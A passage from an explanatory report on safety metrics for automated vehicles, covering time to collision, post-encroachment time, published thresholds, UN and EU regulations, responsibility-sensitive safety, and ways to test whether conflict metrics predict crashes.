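Weng and colleagues use $\beta = 0.001$, so $\epsilon$ is at most about $6.9/N$. With 100,000 steps, they would have 99.9% confidence that at most about 0.007% of steps leave the region. At one step per second, that allows an average of up to about one exit every four hours. An exit means that the vehicle has entered a state for which the method offers no assurance, not necessarily that it has collided.

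The guarantee holds only if the steps are independent samples of the traffic in which the vehicle will drive, so the bound doesn't carry over to another city or season. The next state must also depend only on the present one and on random disturbances, but real driving software often uses its memory of earlier moments. Weng and colleagues acknowledge both points and caution that their results for real traffic may not represent the vehicles' actual safety. Consecutive seconds of one drive are not independent, even if their order is shuffled.

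The bound also assumes that the region was chosen *before* looking at the data, but the method draws the region around the same points it then uses for the test. Every step between two of those points therefore stays inside the region. If the data contain no collisions, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and the bound measures only how much data there is.

On German motorways, Weng and colleagues found a bound of 0.57 per 10,000 steps for cars and 2.98 for trucks, and concluded that the truck drivers' behaviour was more dangerous. But neither group had a collision, and the higher bound for trucks seems to come from having less data, 552 km compared with 3,276 km for cars. Trucks covered about a sixth of the distance, but their bound was only about five times as high, which is consistent with trucks being slower and so recording more steps per kilometre.

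A controller that has crashed can still be rated safer than one that has not. Weng and colleagues compare two controllers in simulated everyday traffic, one that follows closely and brakes hard and one that keeps a long gap and brakes gently. The close follower drove 5,726 km without a collision, while the data for the other include at least one. Yet the method gave the long-gap controller the lower of the two bounds (0.51 per 10,000 against 0.77) and the larger safe region (33% of the possible states against 26%). Weng and colleagues consider it mostly the safer of the two.

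The printed algorithm may contribute to this. It averages the bound over all the random orders, using weights that should add up to 1 but come close only if every step is safe. With 100,000 steps, a single unsafe one would *reduce* the result from about 0.8 to 0.1 per 10,000. A reimplementation should correct the weights, and should draw the region from one set of drives and count the exits in another.

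## What value counts as dangerous, and who sets it?

An automated vehicle that calculates time to collision (TTC) ten times a second produces 600 values a minute for each nearby road user. To decide whether an encounter was dangerous, an analyst has to reduce these values to one number and compare it with a threshold. How the analyst reduces them can change the result as much as which threshold they choose.

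### Minimum, duration and depth

The minimum, which Hayward used, ignores how long the danger lasted. In 2001, Minderhoud and Bovy proposed two summaries that include duration. Both need a threshold $\tau$. *Time exposed TTC* (TET) is the time that the TTC spends at or below the threshold, and *time-integrated TTC* (TIT) also takes account of how far below it the TTC falls. For an encounter that lasts from $t_0$ to $t_e$,

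$$\mathrm{TET} = \int_{t_0}^{t_e} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t) \le \tau]\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{TIT} = \int_{t_0}^{t_e} \max(\tau - \mathrm{TTC}(t),\,0)\,dt.$$

Suppose each TTC reading covers half a second. In one encounter, a van cuts in sharply and the readings are 4.0, 2.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 seconds. In another, a driver approaches a slower van and brakes so gently that the TTC stays at 2.0 seconds for 4 seconds, until the van changes lane.

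| Summary | Sharp cut-in | Slow approach | Rated more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | Cut-in |
| TET, threshold 3 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | Approach |
| TIT, threshold 3 s | 1.5 s² | 4.0 s² | Approach |
| TET, threshold 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0 s | Cut-in |

Minimum TTC and exposure time rank the two encounters in opposite orders, and lowering the threshold to 1.5 seconds reverses the exposure-time ranking. Westhofen's catalogue rates the validity of time exposed TTC as medium at most, because the metric records only whether TTC is below the threshold at each moment, not how far below. Under the original threshold, a TTC of 2.9 seconds counts the same as one of 0.1 seconds. Time integrated TTC includes that difference, but the catalogue lists no target value for either metric. To judge whether an encounter was dangerous, an analyst therefore has to choose a second threshold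 for how much exposure is too much.

Dividing the exposure time by the length of the recording makes long and short recordings easier to compare, but the result depends on where the analyst cuts the recording. The cut-in's 1.5 seconds are 15% of a ten-second clip and 2.5% of a one-minute clip.

### Several road users at once

At a busy junction, a taxi has a separate time to collision (TTC) with every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Suppose its TTC is 1.4 seconds with one cyclist and infinite with everybody else. A minute later, its TTC is 1.8 seconds with each of three pedestrians. The first scene is more dangerous if we compare the minimum TTCs, but the second is more dangerous if we add up the shortfalls below 3 seconds, which total 1.6 seconds in the first scene and 3.6 in the second. We can't compare the scenes by their average TTC, because a single infinite value makes the average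 infinite.

Neither the minimum nor the sum is always right. If the three pedestrians are crossing together, braking once protects them all, and the sum exaggerates the danger. If they are on different sides of the taxi, swerving away from one may endanger another, which the minimum does not show. Durations can also be counted per vehicle or per pedestrian. If two pedestrians are below the threshold during the same 2 seconds, the taxi's exposure is 2 seconds, but the pedestrians' combined exposure is 4 seconds.

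Calculations centred on one vehicle also leave out conflicts it causes between other road users. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped taxi into the path of a lorry, the taxi's own time to collision (TTC) can be infinite throughout.

### Published thresholds

The thresholds in this table are the ones that Westhofen's catalogue lists for TTC and post-encroachment time (PET).

| Metric | Threshold | Study | Traffic or setting |
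|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1 s | Hayward (1972) | Motor vehicles at an intersection |
| TTC | 1 s | Huber and colleagues (2020) | Simulated traffic for testing automated driving |
| TTC | 1.22 s | Junietz and colleagues (2018) | Research on approving automated vehicles |
| TTC | 1.5 s | El-Basyouny and Sayed (2013), Sacchi and Sayed (2016) | Signalled intersections in Canada |
| TTC | 3 s | Autey and colleagues (2012) | Right-turn lanes in Canada |
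| PET | 1 s (critical below) | Várhelyi (1998) | Drivers and pedestrians at a Swedish zebra crossing |
| PET | 1.5 s | Peesapati and colleagues (2018) | Left turns across oncoming traffic in the United States |
| PET | 2 s (normal above) | Várhelyi (1998) | The same zebra crossing |

The TTC values differ by a factor of three partly because the studies used them for different purposes. According to the catalogue, the thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds separate data, meaning they pick out encounters worth counting or examining. Only the 1.22-second threshold marks a situation as critical. Treating 3 seconds as the limit of safe driving would classify much ordinary traffic as unsafe.

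The value that counts as dangerous also depends on the road users and their speeds. A PET of 1 second between a car and a pedestrian at a zebra crossing leaves the pedestrian less than two steps of clearance. Two cars crossing at 50 km/h with the same PET are up to 14 metres apart when the first leaves the conflict area.

Traffic law has long set such thresholds for human drivers, and they also vary. *Time headway* is the time a car needs to reach the place where the vehicle in front is now. The catalogue lists a recommended minimum of 1.8 seconds in Germany, 2 in Austria and 3 in Sweden, while fines start below 0.9, 0.4 and 1 second respectively. The same half-second headway could therefore bring a fine in Germany and Sweden but not in Austria. Within each country, the recommended minimum is two to five times the headway below which fines start, so even one legislator may need separate thresholds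 for advice and punishment.

### Human thresholds and machine drivers

Westhofen and colleagues urge great care when applying traditional metrics to automated vehicles, because researchers designed them mainly to analyse human behaviour. The simplest difference between human drivers and software is reaction time. A car that closes in at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a TTC of 0.83 seconds just to brake. Adding reaction time brings the total to about 1.8 seconds for a driver who takes 1 second to react and about 0.9 seconds for software that takes 0.1 seconds. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the driver can no longer brake in time, but the software still has more than half a second to spare.

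The opposite error is more dangerous. If the software has not recognised a pedestrian, a TTC of 4 seconds is an emergency, even though an attentive driver would have plenty of time to react. No TTC threshold can detect this by itself, because the danger comes from the perception failure.

A low value may also have a different statistical link to crashes when software is driving. When a human driver gets within 1 second of a collision, the likely cause is inattention or misjudgement, and a driver who does this often will probably crash eventually. Software might accept the same TTC deliberately and handle it every time. Developers can also build a metric into the function that the planning software optimises, as Westhofen and colleagues describe. If a vehicle is programmed to keep its TTC above 1.5 seconds, its TTC will rarely fall below that value, but its remaining crashes may come from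 errors that TTC doesn't measure.

*Time to brake* is the time left before a driver must brake at full strength. Westhofen's catalogue rates its specificity as high for human drivers, who mostly react by braking, but only medium for automated vehicles, which can often steer out of danger even when it is too late to brake.

These arguments don't justify lower thresholds everywhere. The driver following a robotaxi is still human, so a threshold for that encounter has to allow for human reaction time even if the robotaxi reacts almost instantly.

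### When nearly every alarm is false

The rarer critical encounters are, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is truly critical and a metric has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. A million encounters then include 100 critical ones, of which the metric flags 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

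$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

Even if the metric found all 100 critical encounters, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.99%. Requiring a second metric with the same sensitivity and specificity to agree would raise the share to about 47% if the two made their errors independently. But two metrics with the same motion model tend to misjudge the same encounters, so the real gain would be smaller.

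An engineer who watches a one-minute clip of each alarm needs 168 hours to find the 95 critical encounters. This is tedious but far quicker than watching all one million encounters. A car that braked hard at every alarm, however, would be undriveable.

False alarms also distort comparisons between fleets. Suppose a second fleet is ten times safer, with 10 critical encounters in a million. The same metric would raise about 10,009 alarms instead of 10,094, which is less than 1% fewer. An analyst who compared alarm counts would conclude that the two fleets are equally safe. A fleet that drives in busier streets could also have more alarms just because the metric flags more harmless encounters there.

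### UN Regulation 157

Legislators must either choose numbers despite these problems or write rules without numbers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses both approaches. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its general rule sets a goal without a number: the system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

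For some situations, the regulation turns this goal into a threshold. If a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The TTC counts from the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, and the vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The fraction is the TTC needed for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The paragraph gives no reason for choosing 6 m/s² or 0.35 seconds.

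Unlike the thresholds used in research, this one marks the value below which the duty to avoid the collision ends, not the value at which a cut-in becomes dangerous. A *higher* value would therefore be more lenient towards the manufacturer.

The regulation also uses required deceleration. It defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision. In a routine lane change, the system must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum following gap, which rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h for cars. Above 60 km/h, national rules apply.

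### What a careful driver could have prevented

To decide whether a collision was preventable, UN Regulation No. 157 compares the system with a simulated "competent and careful human driver". An annex offers two models of such a driver as guidance.

The first model can only brake. When another car cuts in, the model driver goes through these steps:

1. The driver notices the other car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which is beyond normal wandering.
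2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk. A TTC of up to 2 seconds counts as dangerous.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, such a driver needs about 2.1 seconds after noticing the other car to avoid hitting it. If the other car leaves less time than that, the model classifies the collision as unpreventable.

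The delays are meant to represent attentive drivers with driver assistance. The annex's text gives no basis for the 2 seconds except that it was "concluded" that there is danger below this value. In the second model, drivers anticipate a cut-in and brake in proportion to the risk. The model checks sideways and forward movement separately, and the driver reacts only if both checks find a danger. This driver can prevent some collisions that the first model's driver can't, so whether a crash counts as preventable may depend on the model.

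According to the annex, automated systems are expected to avoid some of the collisions that it classes as unpreventable by human standards, so the model driver sets only a minimum for them.

"Reasonably foreseeable" has no agreed number either. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a continuum of likelihood from the ordinary braking of another car to a sudden cut-in combined with full braking on a clear, fast road. Where to draw the line remains a judgement. Nakamura and colleagues' cut-off at the central 99% of recorded behaviour is precise but still arbitrary.

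ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for testing automated driving on limited-access highways, bases its procedure on the same two ideas. Engineers work out which scenarios are foreseeable and which of those a competent and careful driver could prevent, then test whether the system does at least as well. The standard sets a process and a goal but no single TTC or PET limit for all vehicles.

### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

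The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles without a driver, such as shuttles in a defined area. It has a similar rule for cut-ins, but divides the delay into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{\text{limit}} = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start an emergency stop, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. Only half of $\tau$ counts because the brakes already slow the vehicle while the force builds up. For most vehicles, $\beta$ is 6 m/s² and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or not wearing belts, the regulation lowers $\beta$ to 2.4 m/s² for cut-ins by other vehicles and $\tau$ to 0.12 seconds.

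| Closing speed | UN Regulation 157 | EU, most vehicles | EU, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

If a car cuts in with a TTC of 3 seconds at a closing speed of 60 km/h, a robotaxi with belted passengers has to avoid a collision, but a shuttle with standing passengers does not have to, because hard braking could throw them over. The formula shows how each delay contributes to the limit, but the official guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues doesn't cover these scenarios, so it doesn't explain the constants.

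The regulation allows human drivers more time to react than it allows automated systems. When a driverless vehicle crosses the path of a driver with priority, it must leave enough time that the driver, after a 1.5-second reaction time, need not brake harder than 3 m/s². Under these assumptions, a driver at 50 km/h who has to stop before the crossing point needs a TTC of about 3.8 seconds.

For crossing paths, the regulation defines TTC in the same way as time to zebra, but measures to the other road user's line of travel instead of the crossing. A car travelling at 8 m/s, 30 metres from a cyclist's path, therefore has a legal TTC of about 3.8 seconds, even if the cyclist will be gone by then and the usual TTC is infinite. An engineer who programs the usual definition could miss encounters that the regulation covers.

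For pedestrians and cyclists, the regulation mostly sets outcomes. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's curve, reducing the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h would lower a pedestrian's risk of death from 8.3% to 1.5%. The 5 km/h limit is an ordinary walking pace, so the duty to avoid a collision doesn't fully extend to a child who runs into the road.

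A manufacturer may use parameters other than those listed if it documents its own metrics and assumptions and supports their validity with data from vehicles in service. This is one of the few places where the law requires evidence that a metric is valid, and it applies only to manufacturers that choose their own.

For overall safety, the regulation mentions $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. By the $3/r$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this rate would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers must define and justify their own acceptance criteria.

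The amending *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves the TTC limits unchanged but exempts automated valet parking from them. At speeds up to 30 km/h, a parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

### The UN's new regulation

The UN's latest rules rely much less on thresholds. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include a global technical regulation and a separate UN regulation, No. 185, for approving vehicles.

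Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the contracting countries on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than one fifth of them object. This fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case (its argument that the system is safe) and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance metric.

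The goal is for an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, and the guidance would not recommend one approach over another. One manufacturer could use a simulated driver with a fixed reaction time, and another could use crash statistics. This avoids imposing a poor threshold on every vehicle, but it makes manufacturers' safety cases harder to compare. Authorities would also have to judge whether each metric is valid for its purpose.

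### Safe distances and the assumptions behind them

*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, starts from a different question. Instead of predicting what the car in front will probably do, it asks how large the gap must be if that car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

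$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

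Suppose both cars travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and the developer assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The RSS safe distance is then 24.9 metres. A gap of 10 metres is unsafe under RSS, although the TTC is infinite because the cars' speeds are equal. If the developer instead assumes braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car, the safe distance falls to 15 metres. The minimum gap in UN Regulation 157 at this speed is 20.8 metres, which is between the two safe distances.

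RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The vehicle must then respond in a prescribed way, for example by braking at $b_r$ or harder. If everyone keeps to the assumptions, the cars provably don't collide. But the proof doesn't cover a front car that hits a stationary lorry and decelerates much harder than $b_f$. Assuming the worst in every case would produce gaps so long that other drivers would keep moving into them.

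RSS therefore gives a metric and a reason for its form, but no universal threshold. For a set of common scenarios, the 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists what a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard another vehicle may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move, but it doesn't prescribe the values.

In 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium of SAE, the engineering association, recommended that developers track crashes, traffic violations, breaches of a "safety envelope" around the vehicle, harsh movements and reaction times. Another SAE project, J3237, concerns common definitions for driving-safety metrics. The consortium leaves the limits of the safety envelope to the developer, who can easily record fewer breaches without changing how its vehicles drive. In the example with the 24.9-metre gap, assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 would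 shorten the required distance to 20.9 metres.

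## How can one test whether a metric is valid?

Anyone who sets a threshold for time to collision (TTC) assumes that encounters below it are related to crashes. The table lists the five main ways to test that assumption, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other metrics | The metrics rank situations alike | Whether any of them is right |
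| Agreement with expert judgement | The metric matches what trained people consider dangerous | Whether those people are right |
| Collisions in simulation | The metric singles out simulated collisions | Whether real crashes happen in the same way |
| Correlation with crash records across sites | Sites with more conflicts have more crashes | Whether heavier traffic explains both |
| Correct prediction of a change in crashes | The metric follows safety when something changes | Whether it also works for other changes and places |

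The stronger tests take longer. An analyst can compare two metrics on an existing recording in an afternoon, but a before-and-after study needs years of crash records from both periods.

### Do the metrics agree with one another?

*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compares 33 metrics for one car following another, in 51 variants with different settings, such as how hard a car is assumed to brake. It uses two datasets. The first contains ordinary driving on German motorways, with no collisions. The second comes from American test tracks, where seven cars went through more than 1,300 staged emergencies, 117 of which ended in a collision.

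Metrics measured in seconds can't be compared directly with metrics measured in metres per second squared, so the researchers compared rankings. For every pair of moments in the data, a metric ranks the first as safer than the second, equally safe or more dangerous. The *agreement index* is the share of pairs that two metrics rank the same way. For metrics that only distinguish safe from unsafe, it is the share of moments that both classify the same way. The index averaged 0.65 over all comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

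This level of agreement is low, because two unrelated metrics that rarely produce ties would agree on about half of all pairs by chance. On the motorway data, the metrics with numerical values averaged only 0.52. Ties explain some of the disagreement. TTC is infinite whenever the car behind isn't closing in, so all those moments count as equally safe, while a metric based on the gap still ranks them.

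The safe-or-unsafe metrics agreed much better on the test-track data, with an average agreement of 0.92. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many dangerous events in that dataset. But metrics also agree often when alarms are rare. If two metrics each flag a random 5% of moments, they agree on 90.5% of all moments, mostly because neither raises an alarm.

The results for five of the test cars illustrate the disagreement. The last column uses the method of Weng and colleagues that draws a safe region around recorded driving and puts an upper bound on how often a car leaves it.

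| Car | Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Moments with TTC below 3 s | Bound on leaving the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.8% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 0 | 15.3% | 0.40% |
| 5 | 1.99 | 20.3% | 0.81% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 5.4% | 1.64% |
| 7 | 2.87 | 16.5% | 0.55% |

A different car comes last in each column. Car 4 never crashed, yet its TTC was low almost as often as that of car 7, which crashed most. The collision rate is not conclusive either, because staged emergencies are not a random sample of driving.

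Two metrics can also agree because they share assumptions. One version of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) gave almost the same results as a metric called MPrISM, because the two rest on nearly identical assumptions about how both cars brake in car-following. A second metric with the same assumptions adds hardly any independent evidence. Disagreement is more informative, because if two metrics rank the same situations in opposite orders, at most one of them can be right.

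*CommonRoad-CriMe*, an open-source toolbox by Lin and Althoff (2023), makes such comparisons easier by calculating more than 40 metrics on the same traffic scenes with the same vehicle models.

*Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) compares metrics for deciding which objects a vehicle has to detect to stay out of danger. Even metrics based on time to collision (TTC) can classify the same object differently. The *criticality index function* divides the square of the vehicle's speed by the TTC, and a value above 100 counts as critical. At 14 m/s, an object with a TTC of 2 seconds has an index of 98 and isn't critical, while at 20 m/s, an object with a TTC of 3.5 seconds has an index of 114 and is critical. A plain TTC threshold of 3 seconds would reverse both classifications.

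The researchers tested the metrics on the simulated crashes in DeepAccident. Rating pairs of vehicles in both directions and combining several metrics improved classification accuracy by up to 100%. In the best case, accuracy therefore doubled, so it can't have been above 50% before. For their later comparison of pedestrian metrics, Gamerdinger and colleagues introduced the first dataset whose criticality labels account for how objects move.

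### Experts and simulated collisions

People watching a traffic recording can notice what a formula leaves out, such as whether a driver has seen the cyclist. Johnsson cites studies in which observers largely agreed when ranking situations by severity. This agreement makes their judgement reliable, but it doesn't prove that the situations they rank as most severe are the most likely to end in a crash.

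Comparing expert judgments with a metric is still useful for finding false alarms. At 15 European junctions, human observers picked out 1.3 encounters a day with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 1 second, while a calculation over all encounters found 31. When experts watched encounters with a low PET or time-to-collision (TTC), they judged most of them to be fully under control.

In a simulation, the analyst knows exactly which encounters end in a collision and can check whether the metric singled them out beforehand. The weakness is the simulated drivers. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated the morning peak hour at five signalled junctions in Leeds, England, five times each. They used two kinds of driver model. One follows fixed rules that keep a safe distance,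 so its drivers never crashed. The other learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and its drivers did crash, but not at realistic rates:

| Junction | Crashes per year in police records | Crashes per year from simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0 |

The figure of 1,752 extrapolates one collision in five simulated hours to a year of 8,760 hours. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the training data, which contain many near misses but hardly any crashes. A metric that detects these simulated collisions perfectly may only be fitted to this simulator's failures.

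### Errors in the measurements

Tests on real traffic depend on how well the analyst has measured the encounters. Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif (2023), in *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool*, checked a commercial system from Transoft Solutions that calculates TTC and PET from traffic camera video. They collected 120 hours of video at two signalled junctions in Overland Park, Kansas, randomly sampled about 10% of the conflicts the system had found, and timed them by hand, frame by frame.

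The system's PETs were too long. For "critical" conflicts, those with a PET below 2 seconds, they averaged 1.78 seconds in sunny peak hours, compared with 1.45 when measured by hand. The average error was 0.25 seconds in sunny off-peak hours, 0.33 in sunny peak hours and 0.37 in rainy peak hours, although the rainy figure is based on only 16 conflicts. The TTCs were also too long, by an average of 0.17 seconds in sunny peak hours. According to the report, the software has trouble locating a vehicle's front and rear bumpers in camera images.

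In the sunny peak, the critical PETs were 0.36 seconds too long at one junction and 0.26 at the other. These figures don't quite support Kondyli and colleagues' description of the error as systematic and consistent across installations. An error that was the same everywhere would do little harm, because an analyst could subtract it. With this difference and a fixed threshold, the system would count fewer conflicts at the first junction even if the two were equally dangerous.

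The error also puts some conflicts in the wrong category. Those that the system placed between 2 and 3 seconds averaged about 2.15 seconds when measured by hand, so many of them must have been below 2 seconds and should have been classed as critical. The study can't measure how many conflicts the system missed, because the sample included only those it had found.

### Why near misses should predict crashes at all

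Hydén's pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the base and fatal crashes at the tip, implies a simple conversion. If $N$ is the number of serious conflicts in a year and $\pi$ is the share that end in a crash, then

$$\text{expected crashes} = \pi N.$$

Suppose observers count 20 serious conflicts a week at a junction, or 1,040 a year. If one in 5,000 such conflicts ends in a crash, they should expect about 0.2 crashes a year, or one every five years. If the share is one in 1,000, they should expect about one crash a year. Conflict counts can be converted to expected crashes this way only if the share, $\pi$, is known and roughly the same from place to place.

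Svensson's objection applies here because the diamond she found instead of the pyramid changed shape from site to site. Suppose one junction has 200 moderate and 5 serious conflicts a day, and another has 100 moderate and 20 serious ones. The first looks worse if the threshold counts both kinds (205 against 120), but the second looks worse if it counts only serious conflicts (20 against 5). If the pyramid had the same shape at every site, both thresholds would rank the junctions in the same order.

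Johnsson describes two models of how conflicts relate to crashes, both set out by Güttinger in 1982. In the first, a conflict is a dangerous situation before anybody reacts, and it becomes a crash if evasive action fails. Every crash therefore starts as a conflict, so it makes sense to predict crashes from conflicts. In the second, a conflict is the result of successful evasive action, and a crash is the result of failed evasive action. Conflicts and crashes are then alternative outcomes, and something typical of crashes may be missing from conflicts. For instance, a driver who never looks up does not brake hard, and so is missing from a count of hard braking.

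If 1,000 dangerous starting positions occur in a year and 1% end in a crash, there are 10 crashes and 990 near misses. If better brakes halve the failure rate $\pi$, there are 5 crashes and 995 near misses. The number of conflicts then rises from 990 to 995 under the second model and stays at 1,000 under the first. Neither count reflects the improvement, because the brakes changed $\pi$ and not the number of dangerous situations.

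Which model applies depends on the metric. The TTC at the start of an evasive action describes the starting conditions, while PET describes how the encounter ended. In the causal model of Davis and colleagues, the outcome depends on both the starting conditions and the evasive action. Johnsson concludes that a good metric should reflect both. This matters particularly for automated vehicles, which may react differently from human drivers under the same starting conditions.

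### Busy places have more of everything

The most direct way to test a metric is to use it to count conflicts at many junctions and compare the counts with crash records. However, a strong correlation is easy to get.

Suppose one junction has 100 encounters a day between cars and cyclists, and another has 1,000. If every encounter carries the same small risk, the second junction will have ten times as many crashes. A metric that flags 5% of encounters at random would count 5 conflicts a day at the first junction and 50 at the second. Over many such junctions, its counts would track the expected number of crashes almost perfectly, although it cannot distinguish dangerous encounters from safe ones.

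The expected number of crashes is the number of encounters multiplied by the risk in each one. A metric is worth calculating only if it adds information about that risk, because counting encounters is easier. This is the *exposure problem*. A study should therefore report whether conflicts predict crashes better than encounters do. At the Scandinavian junctions that Johnsson examined, TTC and PET did not.

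Lenient thresholds make the problem worse. With a PET threshold of 5 seconds, nearly every encounter may count as a conflict, so the metric effectively counts encounters. A strict threshold avoids this but leaves so few conflicts that random variation dominates the count. If a junction averages four conflicts a day below the threshold, a one-day count will often be anywhere from two to six.

Analysts can account for exposure by comparing conflicts per encounter with crashes per encounter. This is sensible, but errors in the encounter counts can make the two ratios correlate even if conflicts and crashes are unrelated. If the count at one junction is too low, for example, both ratios will be too high there.

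Chance in the crash records works in the opposite direction and makes good metrics look worse. Suppose a set of junctions has an average of 3 crashes each in three years, and the true expected number varies between them with a standard deviation of 1.5, or a variance of 2.25. Random variation adds a variance of about 3, as it does for any count with an average of 3. Even a metric that measured the true expected number without error could then explain only

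$$\frac{2.25}{2.25 + 3} \approx 43\%$$

of the variation in recorded crashes. For this reason, some studies compare conflicts with an *estimate* of the expected number of crashes, which combines a junction's own record with a statistical model of similar junctions. The estimate is less noisy, but such a model usually uses traffic volume to make its predictions, which brings exposure back in.

### Predicting the direction or the amount

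A metric has *absolute validity* if it predicts how many crashes to expect, and *relative validity* if it only shows which of two places or designs is safer. If conflicts fall by 20% after a council rebuilds a junction, a metric with only relative validity supports the conclusion that the junction is now safer. It doesn't show whether the new layout prevents one crash every ten years or one every month, so the council can't use it to judge whether the money was well spent.

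Relative validity is easier to test. Johnsson proposes starting with two designs whose safety ranking is known from other research. The analyst then counts conflicts per encounter at sites of each design and checks whether the metric gives the same ranking. Two sites are enough for a first result, and the threshold can be more lenient than for predicting crash numbers, which shortens the observation period. Johnsson tried this on Danish and Dutch cycle crossings.

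The known ranking may rest on weak evidence, in which case a valid metric can fail the test. A useless metric can also pass by luck, with a 50% chance of ranking one pair correctly and about a 3% chance of ranking five independent pairs correctly. If a researcher tries ten unrelated useless metrics on those five pairs, the chance that at least one ranks them all correctly is about 27%. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best one has a similar effect, although results for neighbouring thresholds are not independent.

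The strongest test combines the two ideas by measuring conflicts before and after a change at the same place, predicting the effect on crashes, and checking that prediction against later crash records. Because the place is the same, many things that differ between junctions, such as their surroundings, stay constant. Johnsson lists a 2013 study by Sacchi and others that compared a before-and-after evaluation based on conflicts with one based on crashes.

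Even in a before-and-after study, the choice of sites can bias the result. Suppose a city has many junctions with an expected 3 crashes a year and rebuilds those that happened to have 7. The following year, those junctions will average 3 crashes even if the rebuilding achieved nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Conflict counts would correctly show no change, but a valid metric would look invalid because crashes fell by 57%. Researchers therefore need comparison sites that had equally bad records but were not rebuilt. They also have to count encounters, because a new layout that drives traffic away reduces both conflicts and crashes without making any encounter safer.

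### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

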